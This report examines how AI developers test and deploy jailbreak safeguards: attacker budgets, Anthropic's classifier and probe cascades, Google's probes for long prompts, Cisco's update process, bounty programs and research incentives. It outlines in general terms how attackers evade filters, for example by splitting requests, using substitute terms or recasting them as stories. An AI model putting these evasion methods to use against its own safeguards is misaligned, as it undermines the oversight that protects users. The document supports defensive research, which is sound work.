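A useful test has to set limits on both the attacker's effort and the harm to honest users. AISI recommends that developers start by stating what their safeguards must achieve. The insurer might decide that informed attackers with 800 calls per goal should achieve no more than 5 of 50 goals, while the filter wrongly blocks at most 0.1% of legitimate messages. It should write down these requirements before the test so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. It then sets the filter's threshold using several thousand ordinary customer messages and keeps it unchanged during the attacks.

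The test attackers should know the filter's rules and design and attack the complete product. The insurer could use two or three different attacker models and at least one experienced person, since each is likely to find weaknesses that the others miss. The insurer can't count on its filter's design staying secret, though real fraudsters will usually know less about it than the test attackers do.

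The budget needs a unit that everyone can count. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses calls to the target model. Every response counts as one call, the attack on a goal ends at its first success, and the tester reports the share of goals achieved at each budget. The size of the budget can change which attack looks more dangerous. On Llama 3.1 8B, the TAP attack achieved 60.5% of its goals within five calls, against 43.5% for a method that keeps trying random variations. Within 100 calls, the random method led by 96.0% to 91.5%. *Fair ASR* counts calls to the attacker's own model separately, and the insurer should also record the hours its human testers spend.

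To decide when to stop, the insurer can follow Carlini and colleagues' recommendation to double the number of steps and see whether the attack improves. If attackers achieve 4 goals with 200 calls each, and still 4 with 400 and 800, the attack has probably reached its limit. But in the study of system prompt secrets, one defense had its first critical leak in round 277, so a tester who compared rounds 100 and 200 would have seen no critical leak and might have stopped. The insurer should therefore set a minimum budget based on what a real attacker could afford, and use the doubling check only after reaching it.

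The same attackers should also try the chatbot without the new filter. If they achieve 6 goals without it and 5 with it, the filter meets the requirement but adds almost no protection.

An automated test of this kind, with fifty goals and up to 800 calls per goal, would make at most 40,000 calls and cost about $100 at the prices assumed earlier. The attacker models and human testers would cost more, and the insurer would need its provider's permission to avoid having its account suspended. A product team has an advantage over academic reviewers because it already has the defense running. Carlini and colleagues recall that researchers who attacked a group of image defenses in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing them.

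Fifty goals still give only a rough estimate of how often attackers succeed. If attackers achieve five of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 22%. The insurer would need several hundred goals to distinguish a filter that fails on 5% of them from one that fails on 10%.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower overall attack success rate than GPT-5.4 (8.3% against 11.1%), but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Opus and 7% on GPT-5.4. NIST, the US standards agency, advises testers to examine results for individual tasks as well as the total. If all five successful attacks got the chatbot to approve a false receipt, the insurer can send receipts to an employee and keep the filter for everything else.

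## How classifiers and probes reached production at Anthropic and Google

A filter that skilled attackers can beat may still be worth running if it uses little computing power and rarely blocks honest users. Anthropic's prototype of Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which was too much for a product. By January 2026, a redesigned version flagged 0.05% of traffic and added roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Google also had to redesign its Gemini probes, because standard designs missed most attacks in very long prompts.

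### The prototype and its successor

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype with one filter for prompts and another for answers. Both are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned for the task. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of the 183 active participants got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. Many of the best attempts exploited the grading instead of the filters, for example by drawing out very long answers that scored points but were of little use.

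Because the prototype refused so much traffic, Anthropic built a more practical version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. This version cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and needed 23.7% more computing than the unprotected model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant.

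The prototype's rules covered all four kinds of weapon, though, while the version with the 0.38-point figure covered only chemical weapons. With the wider rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. Better methods therefore account for most of the improvement, but the narrower subject also helped.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the chemical weapons version for a week, and 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid those four a total of $55,000. It didn't change the classifiers during the test, but in a live product it could have updated them after the first success.

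### Training a filter from written rules

Each constitution lists categories of allowed content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and blocked content, such as help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates the examples, rewords them and disguises them in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. The researchers add harmless material from contractors and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

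Anthropic can change what the filter blocks by editing the rules and repeating the process, without first collecting thousands of real attacks.

The answer filter also has to judge answers that the model hasn't finished writing. After each token, it estimates the probability p that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training minimizes

loss = λ × (text-prediction loss) + the sum, over t = 1 to T, of BCE(y, p after t tokens).

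Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. The text-prediction term keeps the classifier good at modeling language while it learns the new task, and λ sets that term's weight.

In use, the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate p crosses the threshold, so the highest estimate so far decides the outcome. Training on this running maximum from the start was unstable, so the researchers began with the estimate at each token and gradually shifted to the maximum.

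### Reading the answer together with the question

Further testing of the paired filters exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or get the model to answer in substitute terms that looked innocent without the question. These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find versions that reduced the model's capability less.

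Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. Testers found serious weaknesses in it less often, but it cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair because a larger model had to read the answers.

### What a cascade saves

A cascade reduces this cost by running the expensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first sends on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

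c₁ + e × c₂.

Anthropic's first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as checking everything with the second stage (0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43), and the first stage accounted for about 77% of that. At these prices, a cascade saves money as long as it escalates less than two-thirds of traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a 5.4-fold reduction in compute compared with their original exchange classifier. By this arithmetic, the cascade accounts for a factor of only about 2.3. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software cut compute threefold even without the cascade. Multiplying 2.3 by 3 gives 6.9 rather than 5.4, so the published "one-third" and "10%" are probably rounded or leave out some of the compute. Either way, routine engineering seems to have saved at least as much as the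 cascade.

OpenAI's two-stage monitor follows the same principle, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreaks.

### A probe as the first stage

With 77% of the cost in the first stage, a cheaper first stage was the obvious next step, and Anthropic used an activation probe. The probe's weighted sum takes two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each:

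2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 billion in total. The probe needs about 21,000 times fewer operations, so c₁ is practically zero. In Anthropic's later trial, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute was about 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction in the paper.

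Making the probe accurate took two changes to its training. To stop one odd token from condemning a whole answer, the researchers averaged its raw score z over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

They also changed how much each token counts. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% for the shared paragraph, since half of the answers that begin this way are harmful. The researchers gave each token the weight

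wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / (the sum of exp(z̄ / τ) over all tokens)

and multiplied its training penalty by that weight. The setting τ controls how strongly the training concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. The harmless paragraph now hardly counts, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer brings a heavy penalty.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. This nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, however. When it escalates an exchange, the system combines both opinions:

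final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either one alone. Their mistakes are less similar than those of two separate classifiers, presumably because the probe uses the model's activations instead of the text.

### Four versions compared

Anthropic ran the probe cascade in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The table compares the cascade with the three earlier versions. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

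| Version | Computing cost (paired filters = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 19 (10 to 32) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) |
| Two-model cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) |
| Probe cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) |

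The 3.5 in the cost column is a percentage of the paired filters' computing, not the model's. If the paired filters added 23.7% to the model's computing, as in the 2025 paper, the probe cascade adds 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic gives a similar figure of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The older safeguard also has two published refusal figures that are easy to confuse. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for their chemical weapons filters on 5,000 conversations. The 0.073% is the share of live traffic that Cunningham and colleagues found was refused by a later version of the paired filters in the first week after deployment. That version covered all four kinds of weapon and had different thresholds.

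Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is 32% when measured from a baseline of 0.073%. The two intermediate versions also had lower refusal rates than the final one. The probe cascade's clear advantage is that it uses less compute.

The 0.05% is a flag rate, which includes any attacks the system caught, though Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. Because a shadow deployment blocks nobody, it can't show how users react to being blocked, including how many would rephrase the question and try again.

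### One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts

A weakness counted as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The probe cascade has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but the counts are too small to rank the newer versions. If the probe cascade's true rate were the same as the two-model cascade's, testers would still find at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. If it were the same as the paired filters' rate, that figure would be about 12%.

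Together, the three newer versions had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. If all four systems were equally weak, a gap at least this large in favor of the newer ones would arise less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that reading the question and answer together helped, but it is little evidence either way on whether the probe made the system harder to break.

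For the tests of the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old ones with their grading criteria, and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the table probably understates the progress. However, the ranges are too narrow, because the calculations treat every attempt as independent, although one person may submit thousands of similar prompts.

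The bounty programs may also miss the most capable attackers. No tester in the program found a universal jailbreak for the two-model cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Google chose a harder subject for its probes: requests for help with cyberattacks, which resemble security professionals' questions and, to some extent, ordinary programming questions. Gemini also accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and very long ones, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

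| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed when rewritten as stories | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
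| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The averaging probe fails because a short harmful passage barely changes the average over a long prompt. A 100-token passage in a 900,000-token prompt makes up one part in 9,000 of the average. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens it scores as relevant, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still outweigh the passage.

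MultiMax, which keeps only the highest scores, has the opposite problem. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a 1,000-token prompt would set off a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It calculates an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result:

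score = the maximum, over all windows, of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ),

where vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is its weight. One stray token has less influence than in MultiMax, and a short harmful passage can't disappear into a million-token average.

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. A company that retrains its probes for each new model would pay this every time. Kramár and colleagues also had an automated system, AlphaEvolve, write and test about 2,500 probe designs. Its best designs resembled MultiMax and performed about as well as the rolling-window probe.

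The overall error in the table counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. The rolling-window probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. Those rates are far too high for a large chatbot if the probe alone decides what to block, so the live version presumably has a stricter threshold or a second check.

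Google's experimental cascade uses a probe first and sends uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that it made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If the probe costs almost nothing and requests are of equal length, that means about 2% of traffic goes to Flash. They also describe a version that sends 8%, which would cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

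Google put probes into Gemini even though Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. In the story test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once as part of a narrative, and the rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten requests. An earlier procedure that revised its attacks repeatedly wasn't significantly more effective, so attackers apparently didn't need a long search.

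### Keeping a filter working after launch

A paper usually presents one version of a defense, but a company has to keep replacing the version it uses. The fullest public account of how to do this is *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025), from Cisco, which sells filters to other businesses. It argues that any filter can fail, so a company should concentrate on noticing and fixing failures quickly.

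Every night, Cisco's system collects new research papers and security reports, and software scores each reported attack for human analysts:

priority = (T + 0.5 M + S + 0.5 E) / 3.

T is the priority of the technique, M is the priority of the affected models, S is the credibility of the source, and E is how easy the attack is to carry out. Preprints get a lower credibility score because they haven't passed peer review and are sometimes theoretical. An attack that scores 4 for technique, 4 for models and 5 for ease has a priority of 3.5 if its source scores 2 for credibility, and 4.5 if its source scores 5.

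Retraining a classifier takes time, so analysts first write a signature, a rule that matches the text patterns of the new attack. Signatures miss reworded versions, but their effects are predictable. Cisco checks each signature against its whole collection of prompts before release. Meanwhile, software generates examples of the attack for the next round of training.

The labels on those prompts have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a company wants a false positive rate of 0.05% and tests its filter on 100,000 prompts labeled harmless. The target allows 50 false alarms. If 100 of the prompts are mislabeled attacks, a perfect filter will flag all 100 and fail the test. Cisco therefore combines classifications from several language models with signatures and human review.

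A new classifier can also start blocking something that a customer does every day. Cisco never changes a filter that customers are using. It installs each new version next to the old one and releases it in eight steps, over days or weeks:

1. Engineers create the new version.
2. They install it next to the current one in a test environment.
3. They run it on a selected set of prompts.
4. Threat analysts and the classifier's developers review every kind of change in its decisions.
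5. Analysts write signatures to correct systematic mistakes.
6. The new version runs in shadow deployment.
7. The team examines its decisions and any rise in the flag rate.
8. Customers move over gradually, and Cisco can switch them back at once.

Swanda and colleagues say the system works in production but give no detection rates or response times, so their account, though good evidence of the effort involved, is much weaker evidence that the system works.

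Anthropic used a similar process to update Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules to allow specific harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic now sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 5.

The software around a filter needs testing too. In the first bounty program, one apparent universal jailbreak was a bug that retraining the classifier would not have fixed. The bug let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

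### Bounties and incidents in 2026

Before Fable 5's release, a public bounty program produced about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, though two attacks worked on specific, simpler tasks. With no universal jailbreaks in 100,000 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 30 per million at 95% confidence. This result alone therefore doesn't show that Fable's safeguards are stronger than the filters in the earlier table.

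Soon after the launch, someone claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Companies and researchers have no agreed way to settle such disputes. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
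- how many different tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily attackers can find it

A jailbreak scores 0 if it provides nothing beyond existing tools, whatever its other properties. The same jailbreak can therefore become less serious as other tools improve.

The bypass that led to US export controls on Fable 5 in June would presumably have scored 0, because it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic still had to retrain its safeguards before the model could return, which it did by July 1. A company that deploys a filter therefore needs people who can retrain and test it within weeks, even when the jailbreak does little harm.

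Anthropic now also keeps a permanent program on HackerOne, a bounty platform, where researchers can report suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks.

Anthropic wrote in its September system card that Fable 5.1 needed a wider safety margin because of its stronger cybersecurity skills. Even so, the model's classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its scale.

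Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are again one model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards let the company offer Fable to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to maintain these safeguards, since they let it sell its strongest model to more customers.

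### What outside researchers lack

A university team could have invented most of the components, since cascades are decades old and the basic probe was already in the academic literature. But Anthropic and Google had several things that such a team would find hard to get.

Anthropic and Google's most important advantage over outside researchers is live traffic. An outsider can estimate false positives on public conversations, but can't run a month-long shadow deployment on Claude. Anthropic and Google also have the activations of their own models, and Anthropic used a model without refusal training to write training examples for its classifiers. Outsiders can get both from open-weight models, though a probe trained on an open-weight model won't work on Claude or Gemini.

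The companies also control the software that runs the model, and they decide what happens after a block. Anthropic can send a blocked biology question to a weaker model, which makes a false positive less disruptive. A researcher who tests a filter on its own can usually only count a false positive as a refusal.

Deploying a defense also takes money and staff. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty program before it had a version fit for customers. Seven people wrote Google's paper, and its acknowledgments list 15 others who worked on adding probes to Gemini. Most of their work would probably not count as a research contribution, but the probes would have remained an experiment without it.

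Google's results also show how a sound academic test could lead to the wrong choice. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes performed very well on public datasets, where the training and test prompts were alike, but the same kind of probe missed 88% of attacks on Google's long prompts. A team with only the public datasets could reasonably have recommended an attention probe.

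## Changing what research rewards

Universities mostly reward publications, whether or not anyone uses the defense a paper proposes. An academic paper that recommended attention probes, for example, would have counted toward its authors' careers even though the design failed on Google's long prompts. Some researchers want the field to reward defense papers more generously. Others would prefer better-defined problems, or more work on turning existing defenses into products.

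### Counting attack and defense papers

The main evidence on what gets published comes from *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, a May 2026 position paper by Youqian Zhang of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

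The gap is widest at security conferences and journals, with 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers (2.1 to 1). AI venues are nearly even, at 332 to 297. Four of the largest AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, have slightly more defense papers, while computer vision conferences have far more attack papers. The remaining papers, mostly preprints and work from other fields, include 123 on attacks and 131 on defenses.

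These totals depend heavily on which reviews are in the sample. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Dropping one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attacks and 5 defenses, lowers the ratio to 1.1. Dropping instead one review of certified defenses, which cites 19 attacks and 162 defenses, raises it to 1.9.

Zhang also reports an average of 2.15 attack papers per defense paper across a second group of surveys. That average gives a survey with 49 relevant papers as much weight as one with 140. Adding up the papers in the 16 surveys that have both counts gives 1.45 attack papers per defense paper.

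Cited papers are also a selected group, as Zhang acknowledges. Reviews omit work that their authors consider minor, and they lag behind recent research. The counts also can't show that peer reviewers prefer attacks. If researchers submit 200 attack papers and 100 defense papers, and a conference accepts a fifth of each, it will publish twice as many attack papers without any bias. Acceptance rates would help settle the question, but the study doesn't include them.

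For jailbreaks in particular, the picture is mixed. Four of the reviews and surveys in Zhang's data are about them.

| Subject of the review | Attack papers | Defense papers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak guardrails (2025) | 35 | 58 |
| Jailbreak attacks and defenses (2024) | 53 | 30 |
| Jailbreak attacks, defenses and evaluation (2026) | 41 | 8 |
| Prompt-based jailbreaks of leading chatbots (2026) | 25 | 31 |

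The survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues, in the first row, cites 58 defense papers, several times the number of defenses that companies have confirmed using. A shortage of defense papers is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so few defenses are in products. The count doesn't show that defenses outnumber attacks in the field as a whole, because a review of guardrails would be expected to cite many defenses.

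### Why a defense may be harder to publish

Zhang offers several explanations for the imbalance. Each new model gives attackers a new target, so an old technique that works on it can count as a new result. It is also easy to tell the story of researchers breaking a system that people trusted. Researchers who propose a defense have to claim that it withstands even attacks nobody has tried yet, and a later paper may prove them wrong. Even a defense that makes a model more robust can cause other problems, such as weaker privacy.

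Attacks and defenses also affect researchers' reputations differently. According to Zhang, researchers remember a new attack as a discovery about how models behave, even after companies have fixed the flaw, but tend to regard a defense as a temporary repair. Defenses can also cost more to develop, because a university lab can often demonstrate an attack with ordinary equipment, while a working defense may require changes to a production system.

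This is plausible, but Zhang infers it from the literature and doesn't test it. Comparing reviewers' scores would be one way to do so. The near parity at AI conferences also suggests that defenses aren't much harder to publish there.

The same incentives could explain what kind of defense papers researchers write. Someone who needs a publication within a year can propose a new method and show that it stops a known list of attacks. Spending that year cutting an existing filter's false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% would help a product team far more, but reviewers might well call it incremental.

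### More papers or better translation

Zhang discusses the rival view that the field already has enough defenses but lacks the work needed to turn them into usable systems. Defenses may slow a product down, cost too much, or require changes to hardware and workflows, and another paper wouldn't fix these problems.

The history of Constitutional Classifiers fits this view well. The prototype blocked far too much traffic, and making it practical took several redesigns. Wang, Li and Tian give an example from agent security, where academics write increasingly formal languages for specifying what an agent may do. These languages offer strong theoretical guarantees, but ordinary developers don't have the skills to use them. They conclude that laziness or technical conservatism in industry doesn't explain the mismatch.

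Zhang accepts part of the argument and broadens the paper's demand to include deployment engineering, benchmark maintenance and ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang replies that if all this work stays private, nobody outside the company can check or build on it. Anthropic's and Google's papers on their probes support both sides. Most of the effort went into engineering, and other companies can copy the designs because the researchers published them.

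Zhang also considers whether attack research deserves priority while researchers are still discovering how AI systems fail. That may be true of new products such as agents. It is less convincing where researchers have already identified the main attacks, and Zhang points out that the gap between attack and defense papers widened as the field grew. Zhang does not settle which incentives would help.

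### The argument that the problems are badly defined

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the trouble to the research problems themselves. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, they argue that security problems involving language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with image classifiers, on which researchers made little progress in ten years.

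In the standard attack problem for image classifiers, an attacker could change each pixel by only a small amount, such as 8 steps on a 255-step scale, and succeeded if the classifier chose the wrong label. Anyone could check both conditions. A jailbreak can be any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful, so researchers can't say exactly what a defense has to withstand.

Without a bounded set of attacks, researchers can't prove much about a defense, and automated search works less well on text than on images. Most researchers instead use ad hoc methods, such as training on known attacks, adding a filter or randomly altering the prompt.

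Evaluation is harder because the judges described earlier are unreliable and because companies update closed models without notice. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot in March may be unable to reproduce the result in June, and won't know whether the model, a filter or something else has changed.

Rando and colleagues consider four replies:

- Researchers may be facing harder problems because they have finally moved from toy problems to real ones.
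- Jailbreaks may be easier to stop than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. An image classifier must still recognize guacamole while never calling a cat guacamole. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never write.
- Companies can surround a model with enough safeguards to make failures rare. The researchers agree that this protects users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.
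- Newer models are harder to attack. They answer that this may be progress in the average case, while a determined attacker can still get through.

The last reply has become stronger. The UK institute's experts, who were determined attackers, needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak in the newer of two models. The claim in the paper's subtitle that the field "is not making any progress" is therefore too pessimistic about products. It is easier to defend as a description of the science, since nobody can yet prove how much a defense will withstand. The paper also isn't independent of the twelve-defense study, because Carlini and Tramèr worked on both.

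Rando and colleagues recommend that every paper state whether it aims to improve real-world security or scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it by that aim. A paper on real-world security can study a vaguely defined harm if the danger is clear and immediate. A paper on scientific understanding should study a formally defined problem that researchers can measure, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length.

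Authors could adopt these labels immediately with no extra work. But a team whose filter blocks too many honest users might label its paper "scientific" to avoid questions about false positives, while still calling the filter practical in the paper's abstract.

### Results at a fixed false positive rate

Conferences could require any paper that presents a filter for practical use to report how many attacks the filter catches at a stated false positive rate, measured on requests that resemble real traffic. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most published evaluations of agent defenses omit false positives. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), which audits a defense for agents that connect to outside tools, compares six similar systems and finds a usable false positive rate for only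 three.

Some researchers already work this way. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a benchmark that covers 40 kinds of attack, uses detection at a 1% false positive rate as a main measure. Testers must set the threshold on separate data and freeze it before they score the final attacks. They may report results at a 0.1% rate only if they have enough harmless examples, and if they make any claim about deployment, they must also report the number of false positives per 10,000 harmless runs. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's report on its own detector, applies one threshold to every dataset and compares filters at matched false positive rates.

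Computing is a small part of the work of measuring a false positive rate. A fairly precise measurement takes about 100 false positives, which means 10,000 harmless requests for a rate of 1% and 200,000 for a rate of 0.05%. A small classifier could process 200,000 requests in under 15 minutes, but someone has to check that they are all harmless.

Realistic traffic is harder to get. Companies would have to release samples of conversations, with users' consent or after removing personal details, and researchers would soon tune their filters to the standard sample. A lenient standard could also do harm. Letting filters mistakenly block up to 1% of harmless conversations is convenient for academics but far too loose for a chatbot with millions of conversations a day.

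### Reporting delay and cost

The easiest reform may be for reviewers to ask how much delay a defense adds. Researchers who have already built a defense can send a few thousand ordinary requests through the system with and without the defense, then report the time to first token, how long the slowest 1% of responses take and the number of extra model calls. *Gate AI* reports end-to-end delay, as does the guardrail survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues.

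Papers on cascades should also report the share of traffic that reaches the expensive stage. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* describes a competing system whose makers say that over 90% of traffic skips the final stage but give no measured rate. That stage would cost more than three times as much to run if it received a third of requests instead of a tenth.

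Delay figures from different papers may still not be comparable, as the conflicting results for Llama Guard showed. A shared test machine would help, though somebody would have to pay for it and update it. Researchers might also optimize whichever figure the conference requires. If that figure is total response time, a defense that holds back the whole answer will look better than it should.

### Adaptive tests with a declared budget

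The twelve-defense study shows why defense papers need adaptive attacks, but not how large the attacker's budget should be. Nasr and colleagues found no common test procedure among the defenses, so they mostly used the one from each paper. They warn readers not to compare results across defenses.

Comparisons would be easier if researchers declared each attack's budget. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that the ranking of two attacks can reverse when their budgets change. It recommends that researchers report the limit on responses, the rule for stopping, the attacker's access to the model and any calls to helper models. The response limit alone doesn't capture an attack's effort, because one attack may use far more computing than another to write each prompt. The study also recommends sending the original harmful request repeatedly, undisguised, on the same budget, to test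 whether an attack's prompts work better than plain repetition.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) is a good example of openness about limits. It tested published jailbreak defenses with an attacker that knew each defense and searched for fluent text to defeat it. The study failed to build such an attack for one defense within its budget, and it reports that failure instead of presenting the defense as robust.

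The team that built the defense pays for testing it, but also has the least reason to attack it well. A large budget doesn't help if the attacker is weak, and a poorer lab may be unable to afford strong models or experienced testers. Conferences could ask for a second team to run the attacks, but they would need to offer that team something in return, such as authorship or a separate publication.

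### Versions that anyone can attack

Researchers can also put a working copy of their defense online and invite people to break it. For a defense on a small open-weight model, one GPU at $2 an hour would cost about $1,440 a month. Someone also has to check claimed successes and make sure the system doesn't give dangerous help to the public.

Anthropic offered prizes for jailbreaking its chemical weapons classifiers in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal one. The prizes and a famous product attracted hundreds of participants. A little-known university defense might attract only a few, so a month without a successful jailbreak would be very weak evidence that the defense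 is robust.

Publishing the resulting attacks means criminals can use them too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes one compromise. After a public contest with 272,000 attempts against 13 models, the organizers released the test environment and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model. None of these attacks had worked on a closed model. The organizers gave each company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full collection only to the UK and US government institutes.

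### Credit for replications and deployment reports

A team that repeats someone else's test, or describes a year of running a filter, may have nothing new to propose. *Position* (2025) calls on machine learning conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Organizers would have to find reviewers for it, and reviewers are already short of time.

A track only for refutations could make Zhang's imbalance worse, since most refutations of a defense are attacks. USENIX Security has already accepted the twelve-defense study, so researchers can publish a large refutation at a leading venue without a special track. A paper reporting that an old defense still works, or works only with one kind of model, would probably be harder to publish. Product teams would find such results useful, and a replication track could explicitly accept them.

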